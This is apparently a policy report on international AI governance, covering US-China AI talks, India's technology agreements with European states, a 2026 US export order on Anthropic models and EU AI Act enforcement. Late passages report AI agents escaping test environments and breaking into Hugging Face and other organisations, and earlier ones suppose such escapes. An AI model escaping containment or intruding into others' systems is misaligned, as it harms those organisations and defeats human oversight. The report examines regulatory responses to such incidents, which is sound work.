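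Zeff and colleagues report that Carney wants a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board coordinates financial regulators and reviews how members apply agreed standards, but has no legal power to compel them. The United States, China, India and Britain all belong to it. A similar body for AI would be easier for all four to join than an inspection agency. It could identify a government that supervised its AI developers badly, but it would depend on that government for most of its information.

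### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Fudan University (2026) judged that the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two governments. American and Chinese officials held AI talks in September. Roytburg calls these talks the first, although Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Times reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage.

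After Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements side by side. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese version in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "AI".

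| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | Super Intelligence Dialogue, next session "by November 2026" | AI Dialogue, next session "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel, September | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
| Military AI, November | Bessent described an agreement in a television interview | Xinhua's account of the meeting records none |

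Nobody has said publicly what the channel is for. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it, or what each side would tell the other. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese bank during a test, the published text would allow the White House to report it at once, wait for the company to investigate, or decide it was too small to mention.

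Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That account presents this as Xi's proposal and does not mention the dialogue session due that month. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but does not say what they are. It adds that the two leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it.

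Bessent was more specific the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work, and Voice of America did not find it in any written statement from the talks.

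"Involved" could also mean very little, since an officer who had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, even without sleep. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had agreed on a narrower and clearer principle, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders would find either promise hard to check, but each government has its own reasons to keep it, since neither wants a machine to start a war on its behalf.

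The goodwill has not extended to chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including access through rented capacity in other countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and upbeat talks that left the disputes over chips unresolved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

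### Whether a bilateral channel helps a wider body

Private contact between rivals has coincided with wider agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. That summer they and Britain agreed a partial ban on nuclear tests, which more than 100 other states joined, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The hotline did not cause these treaties, but it did not stop the superpowers from supporting them.

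The AI channel could help similarly, because officials will have to decide what counts as an incident and what a warning should contain in order to use it, and a wider body could adopt their answers. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs but analysts valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

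A US-China channel would still leave out other countries. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a test in California and got into computers in Shanghai and Nairobi. Washington could warn Beijing through the channel, while Kenya would find out only if somebody chose to tell it. Once the two governments had dealt with the incidents that worried them most, they might see less need to pay for a system that covered everyone. If they later drafted common rules, as the superpowers did in 1967, countries such as India would again receive a text that two rivals had written to suit themselves.

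The parties to a bilateral deal that needed inspections would also have to agree on who would carry them out. In April 2026, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series*, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general and a candidate for UN Secretary-General, said American inspectors in Iran were unrealistic because Iran was not a defeated power. He said all sides accepted, by contrast, that the IAEA should monitor any agreement. China would probably find American inspectors just as hard to accept as Iran would.

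Rivals have occasionally inspected each other without a neutral agency. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But each side was checking a few known sites for large objects. A frontier developer's training records would reveal far more than those checks did, and both governments might prefer to show them to an agency that had promised to protect them.

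For now the channel is too limited to replace a wider body, because it has no published list of incidents and no inspectors. The more immediate risk is that governments will treat it as proof that the two powers have the problem under control.

Even if the United States and China joined an agency, it could not punish either of them through the Security Council, where each has a veto. Baruch's plan would have removed the veto, which was one reason it failed. Grossi said the great powers' old consensus on Iran and North Korea was gone and that the Council would now act case by case. An AI agency could still establish that an American or Chinese developer had broken a rule and tell the other members, who would have to decide for themselves whether to stop buying from that developer.

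### What a body could do without them

The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) questioned whether global rules could be effective without the United States and China. Treaties that went ahead without the major powers have a mixed record.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has had very little effect on nuclear arsenals. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and more than 70 have since joined. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, and none has joined. No government has given up a warhead because of the treaty, and several are enlarging their arsenals. Its supporters hope it will gradually make the weapons less acceptable, which is possible, but its members cannot make a nuclear power comply.

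The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines did much better, although the United States, China, Russia and India all stayed out. More than 160 states joined. Members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them has almost stopped. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, before newer wars pushed the number up again. The treaty could achieve this because many of the countries that made, bought and laid mines were willing to join, and each one that cleared its mined land made its own people safer regardless of what the United States or China did.

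Frontier AI development looks more like nuclear weapons in this respect, since a few companies in two countries do nearly all of it. The use of AI looks more like landmines. Hospitals, banks and ministries in member states decide which models to buy, and they suffer directly when a model fails. A body without the leading states could do useful work on that side:

- It could test any model sold in members' markets, as well as open-weight models from anywhere, and publish the results.
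- Members' hospitals and power companies could report incidents to it, even if the developer preferred to keep quiet.
- Governments could agree to buy only from developers that accept independent evaluation. With the EU's members taking part, few large companies would ignore that.

Testing and incident reporting also fit Grossi's description of international organisations that still work well under political pressure. His examples were civil aviation, shipping and telecommunications, where members have agreed on a clear objective and the organisation provides a service no country can provide alone. He called AI "a bigger debate than that", but an organisation with the narrow job of testing models would be closer to his examples than one responsible for controlling AI.

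Such a body could not see a model before its developer chose to release it, so if a model escaped during testing, the body would probably learn of it from the victims or the press. Members have one source of pressure on development itself, because the Netherlands, which signed the Call, is home to the chip-machine maker ASML. But if the Dutch government used ASML's exports to demand inspections, it would be confronting both superpowers, including the United States, an important ally.

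A treaty without the major powers can also lose members when one of those powers becomes threatening. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the September Call, had left the landmine treaty by January 2026 because Russia, their neighbour, had never joined it and they wanted mines for defence. If advanced AI became as important to their security, they would have the same reason to leave an AI body that Russia, China and the United States had not joined.

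## What India and European states have agreed on technology

Finland and Norway each made a technology agreement with India before they launched the September Call. India reached larger agreements with the EU and France in the same year. None of these agreements sets up a multilateral AI body. They deal mostly with trade, joint research, payments and data. Nearly all are political statements that a government can abandon without breaking any law, though the trade agreements are the main exception.

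### The EU council and the 2030 agenda

India and the EU run most of their technology cooperation through the Trade and Technology Council, a regular meeting of Indian ministers and European commissioners. They set it up in 2023, and the EU's only other council of this kind was with the United States. Three working groups prepare its decisions: one on strategic technologies and digital connectivity, one on clean energy, and one on trade and supply chains. The council cannot pass laws, so its results depend on what ministries and Commission departments do afterwards.

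The India-EU Trade and Technology Council held its third meeting in Brussels on 15 July 2026. S. Jaishankar and two other Indian ministers co-chaired it with three commissioners, according to Milwaukee Sun's *India-EU Trade and Technology Council ministerial meeting highlights progress on FTA* (2026). The two sides planned a joint AI roadmap and digital wallets that work in both places, ANI's *India-EU TTC Advances Tech, Clean Energy, Trade Cooperation* (2026) reported. They also agreed to finish upgrading the council by the end of the year and to create a first joint innovation hub, which will work on electric vehicle charging technology (*India-EU Strengthen Ties on AI, Semiconductors, Clean Tech* (2026)).

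India and the EU agreed to open formal negotiations on India joining Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, as an associated country. This decision could matter most for Indian researchers. Associated countries pay into the programme, and their universities can then compete for most grants on the same terms as European ones. If India joined, an AI laboratory in Chennai could lead a project with partners in Helsinki and Paris. But the current programme ends in 2027, so India may get little from it before a successor begins.

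Narendra Modi and the EU's leaders adopted the longest list of commitments, an agenda called "Towards 2030", in New Delhi on 27 January 2026. The European Commission had proposed its own version in its *Joint Communication on a New Strategic EU-India Agenda* (2025). The final text, annexed to the Council of the EU's *India-EU Joint Statement* (2026), has 111 numbered items on subjects as varied as wind power and student visas. According to its first footnote, the agenda "creates no financial commitments" and no legally binding rights or obligations.

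Twenty-three of the items come under technology and innovation. India and the EU intend to cooperate on large language models, multilingual training data, and AI for healthcare and farming. They also want to give each other's researchers access to supercomputers and set up digital public infrastructure together in other countries.

One of the 111 items calls for closer collaboration between the European AI Office, the IndiaAI Mission and India's AI Safety Institute "to expand AI safety, testing, and evaluation". The AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission had already agreed in 2025 to exchange information on open research questions about trustworthy AI, according to Asian Lite's *India, EU reiterate commitment to responsible AI*. The 2026 item is a modest improvement because it adds the Safety Institute and testing, but it includes no date or specific project.

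The institutions also have very different powers. The AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers. India's institute, which the government announced in January 2025, is a network of universities and research organisations with no power over companies.

If the AI Office found that a new frontier model could plan a serious cyberattack, the agenda would not entitle the Indian institute to see the result. The two could compare methods, or run the same tests on an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but they would need secrecy rules to share sensitive findings. India and the EU have started negotiating an agreement on exchanging classified information. Its stated purpose is security and defence, but officials might eventually be able to use it to share these findings too.

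### The free trade agreement with the EU

India and the EU finished negotiating their free trade agreement on the day they adopted the agenda. Unlike the agenda, the agreement will be legally binding, but it is not yet in force. The EU's member governments authorised its signature and provisional application on 9 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *EU-India* (2026). Provisional application lets a treaty take effect before every ratification is complete. The Pioneer's *India-EU trade pact likely to be signed on December 16* (2026) reported that officials planned to sign the agreement on 16 December. The European Parliament must then consent, and Deccan Chronicle's *India-EU FTA Expected to Be Signed in Dec* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the expected start.

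Much of Chapter 9, on digital trade, would make ordinary online business easier by promoting electronic contracts and signatures, paperless customs and protection for online shoppers. The Tribune's *India EU FTA promotes paperless trade, e-invoicing to ease cross-border trade* describes a separate January arrangement to make the two sides' electronic signatures compatible. This could eventually let a manufacturer in Pune sign a contract that a Dutch buyer's software would recognise as genuine.

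The exclusions limit what the chapter does for AI. According to The Week's *India-EU FTA* (2026), it leaves out audio-visual services and government procurement, so it gives European companies no new right to sell AI systems to Indian ministries. The Indian Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *Chapter 9 Digital Trade* (2026) also excludes information that a government holds or that others process on its behalf, apart from open data. A European developer therefore could not use the chapter to demand patient records from Indian public hospitals as training data.

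The negotiators postponed the most controversial question, whether companies may freely move data between India and the EU. *India EU Free Trade Agreement*, a paper from the Indian think tank CSEP, explains that the two sides will return to it in a review after five years. That would be around 2032 if the agreement starts in mid-2027. Until then, an Indian company that handles European customers' personal data will usually still need the contracts that EU privacy law requires.

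Article 9.9, on source code, is the clause that bears most directly on AI. Neither side may make foreign companies hand over their source code as a condition of entering its market. CSEP sees this as protection for Indian software companies abroad as well as for European ones in India. Kushe (2026), in *How India’s New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, argues that the clause leaves India worse off, because the EU can examine AI systems under its AI Act, while India has no such law and would find it hard to scrutinise European AI in its banks and hospitals. Kushe adds that India's trade agreement with Britain explicitly leaves room for algorithmic accountability, which the EU agreement does not mention.

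Article 9.3 confirms that both sides keep their right to regulate, but only in ways "consistent with the provisions of this Chapter". It therefore probably cannot override the article on source code, or fully answer Kushe's objection. How much this matters depends on what a regulator wants to know. Evaluators can test a finished model without its source code, but an inspector checking how a company trained it would need much more than the finished model.

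### France

France has agreed more with India on AI than any other European government has. Modi and Emmanuel Macron co-chaired the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when their governments also issued a joint declaration on AI. Macron's visit to India a year later produced 21 outcomes, according to News On AIR's *India and France exchange 21 agreements and documents* (2026). During the visit, Modi announced joint centres for AI in health and for digital science.

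Modi and Macron met again in Nice on 14 June 2026, where their governments adopted an Innovation Roadmap for the period to 2030. In the text published by the Indian Prime Minister's Office, they promise to encourage regulators, standards bodies and technical experts to work together on AI governance, "including for frontier and generative models". This is the only passage in India's 2026 partnership texts with the EU, France and the Nordic countries that mentions frontier models. In the same sentence, the governments add that governance must not stifle innovation or national development, but they do not commit to testing models or reporting incidents.

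The two governments are more specific about children. They plan to connect their work on age checks that protect privacy and on safety standards for AI systems that children use. They also created a joint working group on AI governance, but the list of outcomes from the Indian Prime Minister's Office (2026) gives no members, budget or timetable for it. The group's subject is broad enough that officials could discuss frontier models there.

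Most of the remaining French commitments concern research and business. India's science department and Inria, the French institute for computer science, are setting up the digital science centre, and ten more Indian startups will get places at Station F, a large startup campus in Paris. An annex lists 19 agreements, mostly between universities. India and France also concluded a general agreement on protecting classified information, while the EU and India are still negotiating one of their own.

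#### Indian payments in Europe

France was the first European country to accept the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's system for instant payments between bank accounts. Indians made more than 20 billion UPI payments in August 2025. The French service began at the Eiffel Tower in February 2024. An Indian visitor scans a code with her phone and enters a PIN. Her bank in India then takes rupees from her account, and a French payment company pays the tower in euros. The list from Nice includes a promise of "expanded possibilities" for using UPI in France, but no shops or dates.

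This is convenient for tourists but of no direct use to people with French bank accounts. In November 2025 India's central bank announced that it and the European Central Bank would start work on a more ambitious project, linking UPI to TIPS, the euro area's instant payment system. With that link, an Indian engineer in Lyon could send euros from her French account and her parents would receive rupees within seconds. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also discussed cooperation on UPI with Modi in March 2026, without announcing a project.

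#### How DEPA works

The French roadmap also mentions the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), India's system for sharing personal data with the person's consent. In the roadmap, France and India recognise that DEPA and France's health-data platforms have complementary strengths, and they promise to encourage joint work between the organisations that run such systems. They have not made a separate agreement on DEPA.

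DEPA consists of legal rules and technical standards that let people share the records institutions hold about them. Its best-developed part, which India's central bank supervises, covers financial records and has operated since 2021. Suppose Meena, a tailor in Pune, wants to borrow 200,000 rupees. She owns no property, but customers have paid steadily into her bank account for years.

1. Meena applies for the loan on her phone, and the lender asks to see her last 12 months of transactions.
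2. She registers with an account aggregator, a licensed intermediary that passes on data for its users. She links her bank account to it by entering a code that the bank sends to her phone.
3. The lender sends the aggregator a consent request. The request specifies the account, the 12 months, the purpose, how often the lender may collect the data and how long it may keep them.
4. Meena approves the request, and the aggregator turns her approval into a digitally signed record.
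5. The bank checks the signature and the terms, then encrypts her transactions so that only the lender can read them.
6. The aggregator forwards the encrypted file without being able to open it.
7. The lender decrypts the file, sees her regular income and decides whether to make the loan.

Meena never has to give the lender her banking password or photocopied statements. She can withdraw her consent later, and the bank will then refuse further requests. But the lender already has a year of her transactions, and the software cannot force it to delete them, so her protection depends on the law and on how well the regulator enforces it. Consent also protects a borrower less when she badly needs the money, because she may approve whatever the lender asks for.

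India and France want to apply the same idea to health. The Indian Council of Medical Research and France's Health Data Hub already have a pilot project, and signed a letter of intent in June. The governments hope to extend the method to other sectors and share it with countries in the Global South. Researchers could use more medical data with patients' permission, which could improve diagnostic models. DEPA controls who may use a person's data and for what purpose, but it was not designed to show whether a model trained on those data is dangerous.

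### Finland, Sweden and Norway

Stubb visited India six months before he and Støre launched the Call. On 5 March 2026 he and Modi announced a Strategic Partnership in Digitalization and Sustainability. In their joint statement (Indian Prime Minister's Office, 2026), they agree in one sentence that safe, trustworthy and inclusive development of AI is of paramount importance, but they don't propose any way to achieve it.

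The two governments' practical work is in other areas. They signed memorandums of understanding, which normally create no legal duties, on migration, the environment and official statistics. They invite companies and research organisations to apply for joint funding in semiconductors, energy and 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. India's centre for advanced computing is in talks with its Finnish counterpart, which runs LUMI, one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers. A new working group on digitalisation has to choose priorities and draft an action plan, so officials could still add AI testing to the partnership.

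Sweden's main AI project with India is the Sweden–India Technology and Artificial Intelligence Corridor, a programme for bringing together companies, startups, universities and government agencies. During the New Delhi summit in February, the IndiaAI Mission and Business Sweden, which promotes Swedish exports, signed a statement of intent to develop the corridor, according to News On AIR's *India, Sweden sign Statement of Intent to enhance cooperation in AI* (2026).

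In Gothenburg on 17 May, the two prime ministers adopted the corridor as part of a wider partnership. The Government of Sweden's *Joint Statement on the India–Sweden Summit* (2026) sets a goal of doubling trade and investment within five years. The Government of Sweden's *India–Sweden Joint Action Plan 2026–2030* (2026) adds 33 items, including a virtual science centre that will work on AI, and cooperation on data centres. The plan mentions shaping global standards for digital technology, but none of its items deals with AI safety.

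Modi went on to Oslo, where he and Støre announced a Green Strategic Partnership on 18 May. Most of the Government of Norway's *India-Norway Joint Statement* (2026) is about energy, the sea and the climate. On AI, the two governments agreed only to ask the relevant ministries to explore a memorandum on digitalisation. Their health ministries, however, signed a memorandum that covers AI in healthcare, according to the Government of Norway's *Norway and India to strengthen cooperation*.

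Modi and Støre also agreed to support digital public infrastructure in other countries. An African government that wanted an identity or payment system could get Indian technology and Norwegian help through the same project. This is one of the few commitments in these agreements that would benefit developing countries other than India.

The Norwegian text is tied to a larger investment target than the others. It refers to the trade agreement that took effect in October 2025 between India and EFTA (Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The four states aim for $100 billion of investment in India and a million jobs there. Private companies would make most of these investments, and the text does not reserve any of the money for AI.

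Norway, which wanted stricter conditions on nuclear exports to India in 2008, also welcomed India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The two governments have moved closer on nuclear trade since then, though welcoming an application is a weaker commitment than promising to support it.

The day after the Norwegian meeting, Modi met all five Nordic prime ministers in Oslo. Two of the 33 paragraphs in the Danish Prime Minister's Office's *Joint Statement at the 3rd India-Nordic Summit* (2026) are mainly about AI. One calls for wider access to AI, including computing infrastructure, skilled people and, where appropriate, data. The other supports inclusive and fair global discussions on AI governance that address risks and build "trust and safety". All six governments therefore accepted a text that covers both access, India's usual priority, and safety, the Nordic governments' later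 priority. All the Nordic governments except Sweden's signed the September Call at its launch.

### Germany, Estonia and the United Kingdom

Germany's agreements with India are mainly industrial. In October 2024 the two governments adopted a roadmap for innovation and technology that includes AI research. They added declarations of intent on semiconductors and telecommunications when Chancellor Friedrich Merz visited India in January 2026. Estonia has agreed less with India. The two countries, which have both moved many public services online, signed a memorandum on digital government in 2019. Germany and Estonia also take part in all of India's agreements with the EU.

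Britain signed its own trade agreement with India in July 2025. Under the agreement, software owners do not have to transfer or disclose their source code (UK Department for Business and Trade, 2026). The agreement leaves rules on data flows for later, and Britain can negotiate them if India accepts similar rules from another trading partner. A future Indian concession to the EU on data flows could therefore lead to talks with Britain. According to *UK India CETA chapter 12 digital trade*, which dates from before July 2026, both governments still had to complete domestic procedures before the agreement could take effect.

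Britain and India also launched a Technology Security Initiative in July 2024, which covers AI, chips and telecoms. In October 2025 they announced a joint centre for AI that would work on health, climate, finance and biology. They set aside at least £24 million for a separate centre on telecoms.

### Trade, research, infrastructure and governance

| Area | Main commitments | Legal force and money |
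|---|---|---|
| Trade | EU, British and EFTA trade agreements; goals of doubling trade with Finland, France and Sweden | Agreements bind once in force; the goals do not |
| Research | Talks on Horizon Europe; joint centres with France, Sweden and Britain; joint funding calls with Finland | Mostly declarations and memorandums, with money for some projects |
| Infrastructure | UPI in France; compatible signatures and digital wallets; access to supercomputers; digital systems for other countries | Administrative arrangements, pilots and plans |
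| Governance | Cooperation between the AI Office and India's AI Safety Institute; French working group; Finnish and Nordic statements | No legal duties and no announced budget |

Very little of this concerns the safety of frontier models. The EU agenda and the Swedish action plan together contain 144 numbered commitments. One is about testing AI for safety, and it does not mention frontier models. The French roadmap mentions frontier models in part of one sentence but does not mention testing. The Finnish and Nordic statements endorse safety in general terms, and the Norwegian statement does not mention it in connection with AI.

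A count like this is crude, because one clause giving Indian evaluators access to a frontier model before its release would matter more than dozens of promises about research. None of the partnership texts contains such a clause. The EU item on testing comes closest, since the AI Office can already demand access to models that developers sell in Europe. The existing wording would let its staff and the Indian institute start with joint tests of open-weight models.

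## Whether technology partnerships produce common rules or replace them

India's agreements with European governments contain almost no rules for frontier models. But AI users in India and Europe already follow rules that nobody negotiated at the UN. The states and companies that supply the technology set some of these rules, and governments with large markets set others. The rules can change suddenly, as users of Anthropic's models found in June 2026.

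### Rules that come with the technology

A government that controls the supply of advanced chips can decide who gets them and on what terms. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put India in a middle tier of countries whose buyers would need a licence (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The rule would have let most countries in that tier import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice as many if their governments aligned their export controls with American ones. India's public compute programme is adding 20,000 processors to its existing 38,000, so it alone might have used up most of the basic allowance. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

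Cloud services give a supplier even quicker control. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's access to its own email and documents, although no Indian law required this. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service about a week after suspending it.

Technical standards can create common rules less visibly. If a shared incident database accepts reports in only one format, everyone who uses it must classify incidents the same way. According to IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026), India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has written national standards for AI fairness, robustness and incident reporting, and has set up a working group to align them with those of the ITU, a UN agency. A phone company that wrote these standards into its purchasing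 contracts would make them compulsory for its suppliers, even without a law.

Suppliers can set data rules, as parliaments do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The purpose is sensible, and Anthropic admits that the rule hurts its relations with customers. But an Indian hospital that wanted its data deleted at once would have to choose another model.

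Developers that want to sell in the EU, a market of about 450 million people, have to follow its AI Act. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's code of practice on managing severe risks, according to the European Commission (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Most of those developers are American, and the US has no comparable federal law.

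One company can face several of these rules at once. Anthropic announced that Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian IT firm, is giving Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and building products on it for regulated industries. If TCS sells such a product to a bank in Frankfurt, the US government can decide whether the model stays available, Anthropic decides how long to keep the data, and the EU decides which duties apply. India's government has little influence over these decisions.

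### The export order of June 2026

In early June, Anthropic began sharing its strongest cybersecurity model more widely. A few Indian organisations had received Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in important software, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic then released Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, to the public.

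On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either of two Anthropic models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working.

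Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards, and officials had learned of it. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It also said that applying the government's standard to all developers would stop nearly every new release. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

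The order's legal basis was new, because the Commerce Department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. Mayer Brown also notes that the department relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the licence requirement worldwide. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

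On 17 June President Emmanuel Macron led talks at the G7 summit about giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic began restoring it to American organisations that protect critical infrastructure. The department ended the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

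India still did not have general access to Mythos 5. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, attributes this to remaining American export restrictions. But the letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) removed the licence requirement for both models. India probably still lacked access because Washington had not yet agreed to expand membership of Project Glasswing. Lifting export restrictions on a model therefore does not guarantee that a foreign government can get it.

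### How India and Europe responded

The order applied to allies and rivals alike. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been discussing access to Mythos days earlier. The EU opened talks with the White House because Anthropic could not restore the service on its own.

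European politicians mostly concluded that Europe needed its own technology. Macron called the order a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI but described the reaction as "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to the Grenada Chronicle. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reports. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes a proposal by Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

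The Commission had published a plan for technological independence nine days before the order. The plan would triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Its target is €422 billion of investment over a decade, though the Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have a strong requirement for European control, so American companies could still compete for the rest.

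Indian officials wanted reliable access to American AI and a fallback. At a summit in Washington in late June, S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's IT ministry, said "we can't have abrupt cutoffs", according to Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI* (2026). *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026) reports that he told the South China Morning Post the Americans had mentioned that they would not withdraw technology once they had provided it. "I think that was an assurance," he added. Jacob Helberg, the American official who led the summit, promised only a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing models.

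In early July India was still in talks about joining Glasswing, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Meanwhile, the ministry tested critical government code with other models, which Krishnan put at 60–70% of Mythos's capability. Some Indian commentators wanted a much larger national effort. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes a proposal for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, almost five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget. Others, including Nandan Nilekani, who led the creation of India's digital identity system, thought India should concentrate on applications, Outlook Business reports.

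Gupta found that Indian companies also began to consider the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Once a company has downloaded such a model, no government can switch it off, but the developer cannot see how it is used either. An order meant to keep a dangerous capability under control may therefore have pushed some customers towards models that nobody monitors for misuse.

Most governments responded by asking Washington for better terms for themselves. Regnier's remark came closest to a general principle, but he did not propose common rules on when a state may cut off foreign users. These responses are fairly good evidence that dependence on a supplier leads first to bilateral bargaining. The same governments could still want common rules later, and several signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call in September.

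### How the EU reaches developers abroad

The AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* sets out. If a company in Hyderabad uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Munich, the Act applies even if the company has no European office or server, because the employer uses the ranking in Germany.

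Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information and access to a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model on the EU market or withdraw it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, though losing the European market would often cost them more. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions fail.

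The European Commission's procedures are far more predictable than the American order was. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation that took effect on 10 August covers how developers must provide access, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how companies can respond to preliminary findings. Anthropic had no comparable chance to respond before it had to comply with the June letter.

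The first test concerns the AI agents that escaped during the summer. An OpenAI agent left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three other organisations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both developers by 31 July. According to The Next Web, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained about the OpenAI case that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

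OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January.

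The developers have a serious legal defence. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, so an escape does not qualify, even though an agent that breaks into Hugging Face affects the real world. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the EU's market power will cover finished products much better than the stage at which these agents escaped.

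Market power also depends on a developer wanting to sell in that market. The Next Web notes that the AI Office and its outside evaluators have struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos. The Commission cannot threaten to remove a model from the European market if the developer has not released it there.

### Whether Indian companies and regulators adapt

There is little public evidence that Indian companies have redesigned their products for the AI Act, and it is early to expect much. The EU has postponed most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to 2 December 2027. Duties for systems built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The company in Hyderabad therefore has another year to prepare.

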